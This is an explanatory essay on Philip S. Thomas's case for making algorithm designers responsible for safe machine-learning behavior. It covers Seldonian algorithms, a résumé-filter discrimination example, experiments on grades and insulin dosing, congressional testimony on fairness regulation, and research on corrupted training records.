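# Philip S. Thomas's case for making algorithm designers responsible for safe behavior

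## Why Thomas says users cannot be expected to prevent harm

Philip S. Thomas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, works on AI safety and on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by learning from their results. He argues that the people who design machine learning algorithms should be responsible for making sure the algorithms behave well, a responsibility that now falls on the people who apply them. Machine learning software works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Banks, courts and hospitals use such rules in decisions about loans, sentences and treatment, and some of the rules have treated one group of people worse than another, even though nobody asked for that.

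Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues set out the argument, together with a new framework for building algorithms, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in November 2019. The six authors credit Thomas with conceiving the idea, with early guidance from Andrew Barto. They first submitted the paper in November 2016, when Thomas was a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University; he moved to UMass Amherst in autumn 2017, according to the university's *Philip Thomas* profile. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, a preprint by four of the six, came out in August 2017 and works through their central example at greater length than the journal version. Thomas repeated the case before a task force of the House Committee on Financial Services in 2020 and in talks at Google, Brown University and Johns Hopkins, which UMass Amherst's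 *AI Safety Research* page lists.

### The standard approach, and who counts as a user

A machine learning algorithm takes in examples, called training data, and returns a solution. If the examples are records of past loans and whether each borrower repaid, the solution might be a rule for predicting whether a new borrower will repay. In medicine, the solution might be a policy for setting doses. The algorithm chooses among possible solutions using a score called the objective. For numerical predictions, the usual score is mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and true values, so a lower score is better.

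Thomas and colleagues describe a standard approach that nearly all branches of the field share. The designer specifies a set of permitted solutions, $\Theta$, and an objective, $f$, and then builds an algorithm that searches for

$$\theta^* \in \arg\max_{\theta \in \Theta} f(\theta),$$

which means the permitted solution with the highest score. (For squared error, $f$ is the error with a minus sign in front.) The algorithm cannot compute $f$ exactly, because the true error concerns people whom nobody has met yet, so it works from an estimate on the training data. Side effects appear nowhere in the formula. Anyone who wants to rule one out has to do it indirectly, by changing $\Theta$ or $f$.

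Thomas gives the word "user" an unusual meaning. The user is the person who applies a learning algorithm to build something, while the designer is the person who creates the algorithm, typically a machine learning researcher. Thomas and colleagues' examples of users include a child with a LEGO robot kit, a businessperson fitting a line in Excel, a scientist analysing research data, and a machine learning researcher who puts somebody else's algorithm into the controller of a self-driving car. In Stanford News (2019), Thomas spoke of people who want to "build AI into their products and services".

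A user is the person or organization that applies a learning algorithm, not the consumer affected by the result. When a medical researcher uses an algorithm to adjust an insulin pump, the user is the researcher, not the patient. A bank of any size is also a user if it trains a loan model with an off-the-shelf algorithm. If one company both invents the algorithm and builds the product, shifting the burden from user to designer moves it from one team to another within the company.

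Many of the people Thomas calls users are ordinarily called "developers", and this difference in terms can hide a disagreement. Rayid Ghani, a Carnegie Mellon professor who testified at the same 2020 hearing as Thomas, took nearly the opposite position on blame. Ghani (2020) wrote in *Equitable Algorithms* that a system's developers choose what it optimizes, and that when they leave fairness out, the blame belongs with the human process that built the system and not with the algorithm. These developers pick the metric for a particular application, so most of them are users in Thomas's sense. The two positions can be compatible, because the burden Thomas places on algorithm designers is engineering work rather than legal or moral liability. A bank could be to blame for never asking whether its loan model was fair and still reasonably complain that its tools gave it no good way to make the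 model fair.

### The argument

Put in order, the argument has four premises.

1. People who apply machine learning are often experts in their own field and not in statistics or machine learning.
2. Under the standard approach, preventing harm takes detailed knowledge of the data and of the algorithm.
3. Machine learning systems misbehave too often for a few careless users to be the explanation.
4. Designers can build algorithms that let a user name an unwanted behavior and that then avoid it with high probability.

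Thomas concludes that the burden should move to designers.

Thomas told the Los Angeles Times (*Even computer algorithms can be biased*, 2019) that the doctors and hospitals who apply such tools are "the experts in their field but perhaps not in machine learning". This is plainly true of many users, but not of some whom his own definition includes, such as the researcher with the self-driving car. Thomas and colleagues answer that even a machine learning expert can find it challenging to work out which objective and which permitted solutions would prevent the bad behavior. If they are right, users' lack of training worsens the problem but is not its root cause, and teaching every user statistics would not solve it. A hospital might solve it by hiring a machine learning specialist to stay involved throughout, which is the remedy that the physician Leo Anthony Celi prefers.

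On UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* website, Thomas's group writes that after a failure, researchers should ask how they could have designed the algorithm so that the user could have avoided the outcome, rather than "what did the user do wrong when applying our ML algorithms?" Their reason is that misbehaving systems are common, which they attribute to a standard framework that does too little to give users control. In a 2019 UMass Amherst press release, *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas said that most algorithms offer no way to constrain this kind of behavior because early designs did not include one.

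Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave independent support at the 2020 U.S. House of Representatives hearing. He expected discriminatory behavior to be the norm, and said that the harms generally come from the basic method rather than from racist or incompetent programmers. If the most accurate model overall rejects creditworthy Black applicants more often than white ones, a procedure that optimizes only for accuracy will return that model.

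Kearns's argument is better than the one from frequency because it gives a mechanism that would produce failures even among careful users. Thomas's group cites four sources for the failures, but a handful of bad cases, without a count of the systems that work, is little evidence of how common failure is. Even a high failure rate would not settle what the remedy should be. If most users lack the training they need, that is also a systemic cause, and it supports training, hiring or licensing at least as much as new algorithms.

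The most important claim is that preventing harm takes knowledge users lack. Thomas and colleagues note that a user can restrict $\Theta$ to safe solutions, but only after finding out which solutions are safe, and nobody can tell that from the weights of a neural network. The user can instead subtract a penalty for bad behavior from the objective, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, but then somebody has to choose $\lambda$. If it is too small, the penalty has little effect, and if it is too large, the solution loses accuracy unnecessarily. The right value depends on the data and is in units a hospital manager would not understand. A user who picks half the right weight ends up with much more of the unwanted behavior than intended.

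### A résumé filter

The best support for this claim is an invented example in which a very simple algorithm discriminates and every obvious explanation is wrong. A company wants to predict job applicants' aptitude from a score for the quality of their résumés, so that only the promising ones go to a human reader. It has records of 1,000 past applicants, with each person's résumé score, actual aptitude and membership of group A or group B (women and men, say). New résumés do not state the group. The company uses least squares linear regression, the textbook method that fits the straight line with the smallest mean squared error.

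Thomas and colleagues pick one definition of discrimination among many: the line predicts too low, on average, for one group and too high for the other. Higher predictions for one group do not count by themselves, since that group may really have higher aptitude. The measure is

$$d = \mathbb{E}[\text{prediction} - \text{aptitude} \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[\text{prediction} - \text{aptitude} \mid B].$$

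They then specify facts that the company does not know. The groups are the same size. Aptitude averages +1 in group A and −1 in group B, with a variance of 1 within each group. A résumé score equals the applicant's aptitude plus random noise with a variance of 1.

Résumé scores have a variance of 3, of which 1 comes from differences in aptitude within the groups, 1 from the difference between the groups' average aptitudes, and 1 from noise. Aptitude accounts for two thirds of the variance, so the best line predicts an aptitude equal to two thirds of the résumé score. An average member of group A has a score of +1 and a predicted aptitude of +2/3, which is 1/3 too low. An average member of group B has a score of −1 and a predicted aptitude of −2/3, which is 1/3 too high. So $d = -1/3 - 1/3$, or about −0.67, on a scale where most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3. Thomas and colleagues found the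 same average value of $d$ in 10,000 simulated sets of training data.

The gap appears even though the two groups are equally large, the records are accurate, and future applicants resemble past ones. A user who suspected a missing group or biased records would therefore be wrong. More data would not help, since the method would return the same line and gap even with infinitely many applicants.

Thomas and colleagues answer the objection that a straight line is too crude by claiming that no curve has a lower squared error than their line. This claim is wrong because their derivation treats the two groups as if they formed a single bell curve. The best predictor bends slightly, because a very high or very low score is also evidence about which group the applicant belongs to. The mistake hardly affects their point, since the best curve still leaves a gap of about 0.65.

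The algorithm never uses an applicant's group to make a prediction, yet the gap still appears, so ignoring group membership does not prevent it. A user could instead fit a separate line for each group, but that works only under three conditions. First, the company must know each new applicant's group, which résumés usually do not reveal. Second, it must have enough data. With only five people per group, and a different set of invented applicants, Thomas and colleagues got an average gap of 0.42 from separate lines. Third, errors must count in proportion to their size. If the user thinks one large over-prediction is worse than several small ones, separate lines can discriminate even with unlimited data.

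Thomas and his co-authors say the real cause is the objective. High résumé scores partly reflect good luck and low ones bad luck, so a method that minimizes squared error adjusts high scores down and low scores up. That is sensible for one applicant whose group is unknown, but across a whole group the luck averages out, and the adjustment becomes a systematic error against the group with higher aptitude. Only a line with a slope of 1 removes the gap completely, but it raises the mean squared error from 2/3 to 1, so a method that minimizes squared error will never produce it.

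This diagnosis is right but incomplete. Squared error produces the gap only in combination with a noisy résumé score and a real difference between the groups. If résumés measured aptitude perfectly, the same algorithm with the same objective would return a slope of 1 and no gap. With half the noise variance, the slope would be 0.8 and the gap 0.4. This partly supports Thomas, because even the people who invented the example, and knew every number in it, named only one of the three causes. A personnel department can hardly be expected to do better. But the company could do something no designer can, which is to ask applicants for a work sample as well as a résumé. The better measurement would both shrink the gap and improve the predictions.

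### Could the user simply check?

A user can notice a gap without understanding it. The company could set aside half of its 1,000 records, train on the rest, and then subtract one group's average error on the held-back records from the other's. With 250 people from each group, chance would move the result by only about 0.07 either way, so a gap of 0.67 would be hard to miss. Thomas accepts the general point. He told the U.S. House of Representatives hearing that some definitions of fairness, such as those that limit rates of false positives and false negatives, can be tested from a system's behavior without looking at its code.

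He answers that checks like this are the extra data analysis that users should not have to do. That seems too generous to users when the gap is large. A company that filters job applications by computer can be expected to compare two averages, and if it doesn't, the likely reason is that nobody thought to look. Thomas's framework does not help in that case, because Thomas and colleagues explicitly exclude undesirable behavior that the user never considered.

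Thomas's argument is stronger about what comes after detection. Suppose the company changes something and wants to know whether the gap is now below 0.05. With the same 500 records, it cannot distinguish a gap of that size from no gap. And if it tries ten repairs and checks each on the same records, one may pass by luck. Working out how much data is enough, and how far to trust a check after using it several times, is statistical work in which mistakes are easy to make and hard to see. A designer can do this work once for everybody by building the check into the algorithm, so that it returns a solution only when the evidence is good enough. Thomas told the Los Angeles Times that this makes the designer's job harder, because the algorithm has to be built without knowing which behavior a future user will want to forbid.

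The résumé example therefore supports the claim that asking users to find and remove the cause of a failure is a bad plan even for the simplest algorithm in common use, and that an algorithm that limits the gap directly would spare them the search. It does not show that designers are best placed to prevent failures in general, and it gives a reason to doubt that they are. Changing the slope from 2/3 to 1 alters every prediction but keeps the applicants in the same order. If the company passes the top fifty résumés to a human reader, the same fifty people get through before and after the repair. The repair matters only if the company uses a fixed cutoff, and the designer of a regression algorithm cannot know which method the company uses.

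Other failures begin before any algorithm runs. The Los Angeles Times described a program that selected patients for extra care coordination and enrolled too few Black patients, largely because it relied on past health spending, which had been lower for Black patients. A hospital worker might well know that spending is a poor measure of need, but the designer of a general-purpose learning algorithm probably would not.

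## What the designer is asked to guarantee

Thomas does not ask designers to foresee problems like the one with health spending. He asks them to build algorithms that accept a user's own definition of bad behavior and then avoid it with a probability that the user also chooses. Thomas and colleagues write the guarantee as

$$\Pr(g(a(D)) \le 0) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $D$ is the training data and $a$ is the algorithm, so $a(D)$ is the solution that the algorithm returns after training on that data. The user supplies $g$, which measures undesirable behavior and is zero or less when the behavior is acceptable. For the company with the résumé filter, $g$ could be the size of the gap between the groups minus 0.1, so any gap above 0.1 would be unacceptable. The user also picks $\delta$ (delta), the highest acceptable probability of the algorithm returning a solution that breaks the limit. If $\delta$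 is 0.05, the algorithm must respect the limit with a probability of at least 95%.

Thomas and colleagues call $g$ and $\delta$ together a behavioral constraint. An algorithm that satisfies all its behavioral constraints is "Seldonian", after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Thomas and colleagues require only high probability because, as they wrote in the 2017 preprint, nobody can guarantee in general that a learning algorithm will never misbehave.

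### Why the constraint is on the algorithm

The data are the only source of randomness in the formula. If the company collected its records many times, from a new set of applicants each time, and trained on each dataset, then with $\delta = 0.05$, at most about 5% of the resulting solutions would have a gap above 0.1.

A single solution has no such probability. Once the company has a particular line, the line's gap for future applicants is a fixed but unknown number that is either within the limit or not. Thomas and colleagues also reject requiring that the data support each permitted solution as safe with 95% confidence, because an algorithm searches through many solutions. If 20 of them are unsafe and each has an independent 5% chance of looking safe by luck, the chance that at least one looks safe is 64%, and the search may well return it.

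The constraint therefore has to cover the whole procedure, including the search for a solution. UMass Amherst's tutorial stresses that a candidate algorithm satisfies the constraint, not a candidate solution. A user with one data set cannot see what the algorithm would have returned on all the others, so the burden shifts to the designer, who has to establish the guarantee before anyone uses the algorithm.

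The formula does not specify who should provide the guarantee. A hospital statistician could train an ordinary model on half of the hospital's records, test it once on the other half with a suitable margin for error, and discard it if it failed. This procedure would provide the same guarantee, with the statistician doing the designer's work. The reason to give that work to researchers is still that they can do it once for everybody.

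### Three duties

The designer's first duty is to state a goal. Under the standard approach, the goal describes the best solution. Thomas and colleagues replace it with a description of the best algorithm:

$$\arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} f(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(g_i(a(D)) \le 0) \ge 1-\delta_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of algorithms that the designer considers, $f$ now scores whole algorithms, and there are $n$ constraints, each with its own $\delta$. Finding the best algorithm is usually intractable, so the designer of a Seldonian algorithm only has to aim for a high score, but the algorithm must satisfy the constraints. The probability guarantee applies to each constraint separately, so a user who wants two of them to hold together with 95% probability has to combine them into one.

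Next, the designer has to provide an interface that lets the user define $g$ without knowing its value for any solution. Thomas and colleagues built several. In their regression algorithm, the user supplies a statistic the algorithm can compute from data, and $g$ is its expected value. In their classification algorithm, the user types an expression. UMass Amherst gives the example |FN[male] - FN[female]| ≤ 0.1, which limits the difference between the false negative rates for men and women to ten percentage points. For insulin dosing, a medical researcher could label past blood sugar traces that show dangerous lows, without knowing which pump settings cause them.

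With these interfaces, the user doesn't have to choose the penalty weight $\lambda$. A limit of 0.1 on a gap in predicted aptitude is in units of aptitude, which a personnel manager can understand. But to type the expression, the user still has to know what a false negative rate is and why it might matter. The labels are much closer to something a non-expert could use. The researchers wrote all the constraints themselves in the *Science* experiments, so the results are evidence about the algorithms but don't show whether a doctor or a bank manager could use the interface.

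The designer's last duty is to build an algorithm that satisfies whatever constraint the user enters, or else returns No Solution Found. Thomas and colleagues formally define this answer as a solution whose $g$ is zero or less, so returning it never counts as a violation. It suits cases where the algorithm is only meant to improve on an existing way of making the decision, such as a doctor's current dosing plan. They concede that their formulation may not be viable when someone needs a new decision rule immediately. The existing practice may also be bad, and returning No Solution Found leaves it in place.

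The guarantee alone is easy to provide, because an algorithm that always answered No Solution Found would satisfy every constraint, though it would be useless. The difficult part is designing an algorithm that provides the guarantee and still returns good solutions from the amount of data users have.

### How the algorithm tests its own answer

The algorithm usually splits the data in two, uses one part to choose a single candidate solution, and uses the other to test whether that candidate is safe. Thomas and colleagues' regression algorithms use 20% of the data for choosing and 80% for testing. The split matters because a candidate chosen for its performance on certain records tends to perform better on those records than on new data.

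In the choosing step, the algorithm looks for the solution with the best score among those it predicts will pass the safety test. These predictions tend to be overconfident when the objective and the constraint conflict, according to UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*. In one version, Thomas and colleagues compensate by doubling the predicted margin of error. A poor choice at this stage makes the algorithm more likely to return No Solution Found, but it does not weaken the guarantee, which depends only on the safety test.

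The safety test computes an upper bound on $g$ that is very unlikely to be too low. One way to do this is Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages of independent measurements that lie within a known range. If the range has width $b$ and there are $m$ measurements, the bound is

$$\text{average} + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The true value of $g$ exceeds this bound with probability at most $\delta$. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. An unsafe candidate can pass only if the bound is too low, so it passes with probability at most $\delta$.

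Suppose a hospital wants an alarm for a dangerous infection. The alarm should catch as many cases as possible, but the hospital will not accept false alarms for more than 15% of patients, so $g$ is the false alarm rate minus 0.15. The hospital sets $\delta$ to 0.05. Each patient in the test data contributes 0.85 if there was a false alarm and −0.15 if not, a range of 1. If the candidate gives false alarms for 10% of these patients, the average is −0.05.

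| Patients in the safety test | Average | Margin | Upper bound | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.05 | 0.039 | −0.011 | returns the candidate |
| 400 | −0.05 | 0.061 | +0.011 | No Solution Found |

The candidate looks equally good in both cases, but 400 patients are too few to rule out an actual false alarm rate above 15%. At this average, the test needs about 600 patients, or 750 records in total if a fifth are used to choose the candidate.

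Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution within the range, which makes it very cautious. Student's t-test, a standard method in medical research, uses the spread seen in the data and gives a margin of only about 0.025 for the same 400 patients, so the candidate would pass. However, the t-test is exact only if the average is normally distributed, which is roughly true for large samples but almost never exactly true. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee relies on reasonable but false assumptions like this one.

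A designer can take over the statistical work, but the user still needs enough data. On the résumé problem, with a limit of 0.1 on the gap, the Seldonian algorithm needed around 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time, and the quasi-Seldonian one needed around 10,000. The company in the example has 1,000, so it would usually get No Solution Found from either.

In practice, users mostly get the approximate guarantee. The later Seldonian Toolkit, a UMass Amherst software package, supports only quasi-Seldonian algorithms. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a user might not know which false assumptions an algorithm relies on, and that some could be bad enough to make it irresponsible to use. They propose that researchers state the assumptions clearly. Users must then exercise a little of the statistical judgment that the framework was meant to spare them, although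 deciding whether to trust a t-test on thousands of records is much easier than finding the cause of the résumé gap.

### Grades, fairness and insulin

Thomas and colleagues tried the framework on three kinds of problem. They describe the applications as proof of principle and say nobody should deploy the resulting solutions as they are.

The first task was to predict the average grades of 43,303 students in Brazil over their first three semesters at university, on a four-point scale, from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods (least squares regression, a small neural network and a random forest) predicted too high for men and too low for women, with gaps of 0.27 to 0.28 grade points. A quasi-Seldonian regression algorithm, with a limit of 0.05 on the gap and a $\delta$ of 0.05, reduced the gap to 0.03 but had a slightly higher squared error. With an ordinary penalty for discrimination,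 the gap depended on the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. It was 0.26 with $\lambda$ at 0.1 and 0.04 with $\lambda$ at 1.

The quasi-Seldonian algorithm returned a solution in all 43,303 runs, but each run trained on every student except one, so any two training sets were almost identical. This makes the experiment close to a single trial. It shows that the method can find a solution in real data under a narrow limit, but it cannot show how often the method would fail on fresh data.

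The classification experiment is a better test of that. The task was to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0, and Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials at each of many training set sizes, with a new sample of students each time. They imposed five definitions of fairness in turn:

- disparate impact, which compares the ratio of the shares of men and women with a favorable prediction
- demographic parity, which compares the difference between those shares
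- equal opportunity, which compares false negative rates
- predictive equality, which compares false positive rates
- equalized odds, which compares both kinds of error

The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers both kept their failure rates below 5% for all five fairness definitions. Standard classifiers usually broke the limits, and two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each did so under at least one definition.

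The comparison was partly uneven. Fairness Constraints was built only for disparate impact, and the Fairlearn code enforced just two of the five fairness definitions, so Thomas and colleagues used one of those two as a stand-in for the rest. They used Fairlearn's first public version; according to the Seldonian Toolkit's documentation, Fairlearn has since added more definitions. More tellingly, both methods often returned unfair solutions from small data sets even under definitions they were built for. But they always had to return a solution, while the Seldonian algorithms could return No Solution Found, which counted as a success, and often did so when there was little data. The limits were also fairly loose. Under demographic parity, for instance, the shares of men and women with a favorable prediction could differ by 15 percentage points.

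The third problem was insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Before each meal, a formula calculates the dose from the patient's blood sugar and the carbohydrates in the meal, using two settings that someone must tune to the patient. A physician's plan gives a range for each setting, and the simulation draws a new pair of settings from these ranges every day. The algorithm considers 27 narrower pairs of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area. It estimates how well each pair of ranges would perform using data from past days whose settings fell inside it.

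This algorithm was also quasi-Seldonian, but it did not split the data. It tested all 27 candidates on the same days. Because testing more candidates raises the chance that one passes by luck, it divided $\delta$ by 28, with one share for each candidate and one for the existing plan. The constraint was that low blood sugar must not be more prevalent under a new plan than under the existing one.

In 200 trials with one simulated adult, the algorithm never broke the constraint. It sometimes found a new plan after one month of data and always did after five. A standard algorithm with the same estimates but no constraint often made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The record was perfect partly because Thomas and colleagues used a second simulated patient to steady the estimates. Without that patient, the algorithm sometimes broke the constraint,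 but at a rate well under 5%.

The safety constraint caused little delay. The standard algorithm needed roughly 75 days of data before 95% of its plans were safe, and the quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return plans frequently at about the same point. So the constraint mattered mostly in the first weeks, when it kept the patient on the existing plan.

The new plans increased the time that the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the original constraint did not forbid. When Thomas and colleagues replaced that constraint with one forbidding this increase, the algorithm returned No Solution Found in all 32 trials. This was correct, because each of the 27 candidates either broke the new constraint or made the treatment worse by the main objective.

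### What δ does not promise

In the hospital example, $\delta$ is the maximum probability, 5%, that the training data lead the algorithm to return an alarm with a false-alarm rate above 15%. Even if the alarm meets that limit, a patient's chance of getting a false alarm can be as high as 15%. UMass Amherst's website describes $\delta$ as the maximum probability that an algorithm will "produce undesirable behavior", which a reader could easily take to mean that each patient has at most a 5% chance of harm.

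*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee closer to the mistaken reading. Its method adjusts how far a new policy may depart from a trusted one, so that the expected rate of violations in use stays at or below a level the user sets.

Since $g$ is usually an average, it can also hide differences between people. An alarm that meets the 15% limit overall could go off wrongly for half of the patients on one ward. The insulin constraint is also an average, and it compares the new plan with the physician's. The simulated patient had low blood sugar about 1% of the time under the physician's plan, and a new plan that left this unchanged would have passed. If the physician's plan had been dangerous, an equally dangerous one would have passed too.

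The guarantee limits how often a run returns an unsafe solution, but a user would also like to know how likely a returned solution is to be unsafe. Suppose an algorithm trains on 1,000 small data sets and chooses an unsafe candidate 900 times. If 36 of those pass the safety test by luck, and 64 of the 100 safe candidates pass, the algorithm returns 100 solutions, of which 36 are unsafe. Its failure rate over all 1,000 runs is 3.6%, within a $\delta$ of 5%, because the 900 answers of No Solution Found count as successes. But a user who receives a solution has a 36% chance of getting an unsafe one. That share would be far lower with plenty of data and mostly safe candidates, but $\delta$ does not limit it.

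Repeated use weakens the guarantee further. Thomas and colleagues note that if a user runs the algorithm $k$ times, the chance of getting at least one unsafe solution can be as high as $k\delta$. If a hospital retrains its alarm every month with a $\delta$ of 5%, that chance could reach 60% after a year. The hospital could choose a smaller $\delta$, which would require more data, but only if someone there knows about the problem. Thomas and colleagues leave a guarantee that covers any number of runs to future work.

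## What stays with users and regulators

Users keep some responsibility even when the designer has done everything Thomas asks. For example, a hospital that retrains its alarm every month has to know that the risk adds up with each retraining. How much responsibility users keep depends on whether the word means a duty to build in a way of controlling the algorithm, blame after a failure, or legal liability, which lets a court or regulator impose a penalty. Thomas gives designers the duty to build in control, but his *Testimony to the House Committee on Financial Services* (2020) does not discuss whether they should be legally liable.

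Thomas told the Los Angeles Times that an algorithm with this control built in is "much easier for people to use responsibly", which implies that responsible use is still up to the user.

Thomas has said less about blame. His group advises researchers to look for repairs by asking how a better design could have prevented a failure, but this does not excuse a bank that ignored its own loan data. Two other witnesses at the 2020 U.S. House of Representatives hearing addressed blame more directly. Bari Williams, a lawyer who advises technology companies, rejected the excuse that "the model did it", since people create the models. Makada Henry-Nickie of the Brookings Institution wanted financial regulators to be able to hold bad actors accountable whatever their intent, and said that disclosing a problem does not free a company from liability. Thomas's argument depends on distinguishing the inventor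 of a learning algorithm from the company that trains a model with it, but neither witness made that distinction.

In his testimony, Thomas asked how regulators can tell improper use of machine learning from failures that happen even with proper use. If 200 lenders each train a loan model with a δ of 5% and follow the instructions perfectly, up to ten of them, on average, could still end up with an unfair model through bad luck in their data. A regulator would have little reason to suspect carelessness after finding eight unfair models, but plenty after finding forty. Even then, the count alone would not show which lenders were careless. It would help to have the audit trail Ghani proposed at the hearing, in which companies would disclose what they told a system to achieve and how they tested it, rather than the code or the data.

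### What the user still decides

The user has to define undesirable behavior because the right definition depends on how the algorithm's prediction is used. Ghani gave the example of predicting that someone may commit a crime. A false alarm is much worse than a missed case if the police respond by arresting the person, but missing someone who needs help is much worse if the city sends a mental health team, so the same predictions call for different constraints.

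The user also chooses δ. In their earlier work on digital marketing, Thomas and colleagues let the user pick both δ and the lowest performance allowed for a new policy. A smaller δ requires more data. In the hospital alarm example, the safety test needs about 600 patients for a δ of 5%, 920 for 1% and 1,380 for 0.1%. A hospital with plenty of records can cut the risk fifty-fold by using a little over twice the data. But no formula can determine what risk is acceptable, and the person who picks δ is rarely the one harmed if the algorithm fails.

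If the algorithm returns No Solution Found, the user can keep the existing practice, collect more data, relax the constraint, or give up on guarantees and use a standard algorithm. The hospital that had only 400 test patients could have used its alarm if it had accepted false alarms for 17% of patients instead of 15%. The ward's nurses and doctors, not the designer, have to judge whether they can cope with the extra false alarms. The designer also can't stop an impatient manager from relaxing the limit until a solution passes.

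All these choices assume that the user trains the model. A hospital that buys a finished model gets much less from Thomas's framework. As Prinster and colleagues point out, a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate an existing solution from another algorithm.

### Who should define fairness

In his testimony, Thomas said that choosing a definition of fairness "should likely fall to regulators and social scientists". Machine learning researchers would advise them on which definitions can be satisfied at the same time, what unexpected behavior each might cause, and how much each might reduce profits. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions, he said, and many of them conflict.

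His example was the prediction of university grades. One definition of fairness requires the average prediction to be the same for men and women. Another, the one in the résumé example, requires the average error to be the same. Thomas said that no system, human or machine, could satisfy both in this case. The reason is simple arithmetic. If each gap is the women's average minus the men's, then

$$\text{gap in errors} = \text{gap in predictions} - \text{gap in true grades}.$$

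Suppose that women's true grades average 3.0 and men's 2.7. If the system's average prediction is the same for both groups, the gap in average errors is −0.3. An average prediction of 2.85, for instance, is 0.15 too low for women and 0.15 too high for men. To make the average errors equal, the system has to predict grades that average 0.3 higher for women. The conflict disappears only if the true averages are equal, so better data or a better algorithm would not remove it.

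Suppose a university asks a Seldonian algorithm to keep both gaps within 0.1. No solution can do that, because the two gaps always differ by 0.3, so the algorithm will almost always return No Solution Found. It also returns this when there is too little data, so a university that doesn't know the limits are impossible might collect records for years that cannot help. Limits of 0.2 on both gaps would be possible. Someone has to work this out for each application, so researchers can't stop giving the advice Thomas expects from them once they publish the algorithm.

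When a congressman asked about such conflicts at the hearing, Thomas answered that choosing one definition means treating the unfairness that the other forbids as "necessarily okay". Kearns added that protecting different groups can also conflict, so more fairness by race may unavoidably mean less fairness by gender. He thought "key stakeholders" should decide which groups to protect and from what harms. Ghani complained that the decision too often falls to a system's developers by default, and wanted policymakers and the affected communities to take part. Thomas did not give those communities a role of their own, though the regulators and social scientists in his proposal might consult them.

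Existing law complicates Thomas's division of labor. He told the task force's chairman that his algorithms could already enforce most definitions of fairness, though only with high probability. But Kearns said at the same hearing that consumer finance law, where it deals with fairness at all, usually restricts the information a model may use. He considered this a mistake, because a ZIP code can reveal a lot about an applicant's race. A lender whose model used race to equalize wrongful refusals could satisfy a Seldonian constraint and still break such a rule. So regulators may have to change the rules before lenders can use what designers have built.

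### Regulating the process or the outcome

Thomas warned Congress against demanding certainty. The data a company uses to check its system may not represent the people the system later serves, so for many definitions of fairness nobody can promise a fair result. In his written testimony, but not his spoken statement, he suggested that lawmakers might "regulate the process rather than the outcome". They could require companies to use algorithms that are fair with high probability and to have a way to quickly find and repair unfair behavior. He also argued that an official definition of fairness would protect companies that meet one reasonable standard from accusations based on another.

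Ghani, by contrast, recommended that regulators make their rules "outcome-focused". He wrote that they already control the inputs to decisions and often the process, but do not always look at the results.

Thomas's point about certainty does not defeat this proposal, because uncertainty is greatest before a company starts using a system. Once a lender has decided 50,000 applications, a regulator can measure the gap in approval rates quite precisely. Thomas's own requirement to find and repair unfair behavior also depends on somebody measuring results. His argument does support leniency toward a company that took proper care and was unlucky. Some results are hard to measure even after a system is in use. As Ghani noted, nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

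If a rule about process required only that lenders use an algorithm with a guarantee, a lender could comply by setting a very loose limit or a large δ. The regulator would also have to set those numbers, or at least review them.

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and deployers, who use such systems in their work, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A bank that trains a loan model for its own use is both, though Thomas would simply call it the user, and a researcher who only publishes a learning algorithm is neither. The Act therefore puts duties on many of the people whose burden Thomas wants to lighten, though he does not make this comparison himself. Providers of high-risk systems must keep monitoring them after release, according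 to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. The rules for such uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. These duties are compatible with Thomas's proposal, since they give a bank more reason to want an algorithm that helps it meet them.

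### Supplying sound data

The guarantee in Thomas's framework holds only if the training records are sound and come from the same population the system will serve. Users normally have to ensure both. Thomas's group has tried to shift part of this work to designers, and the results show how much designers can do about bad data.

In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Ozisik and Thomas studied how corrupted records affect safety tests that use an existing policy's records to estimate how well a new policy would perform. These tests give a record more weight if the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to make the same decisions. A single false record with a huge weight and a perfect outcome can therefore make a bad policy look good.

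The researchers took a policy they knew was worse than the existing one and added false records to a data set of 1,500, using both a simple navigation puzzle and a diabetes simulator. In both cases, one version of the safety test wrongly approved the worse policy after they added 49 false records, about 3% of the data. Another version, which normally gives more accurate estimates, approved it after one false record. They wrote that a morning of data from a wrongly set insulin pump could amount to 49 records.

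The false records were the most damaging that an attacker who knew the test could invent. Ordinary typing errors would usually do less harm. But a user cannot simply delete records that look suspicious, because records of rare but important events can look suspicious too.

As a remedy, Ozisik and Thomas built Panacea, an algorithm that caps the weight of each record. At its strictest setting, it raised the number of false records needed to defeat the more fragile test in the diabetes simulator from 1 to 65. However, the user has to specify the largest number of bad records the data might contain and how much distortion to tolerate, and both are harder to set than δ. In the experiments, Ozisik and Thomas entered the true number of false records, which a hospital would not know. When the tolerance was set too high, one false record was again enough to defeat the test.

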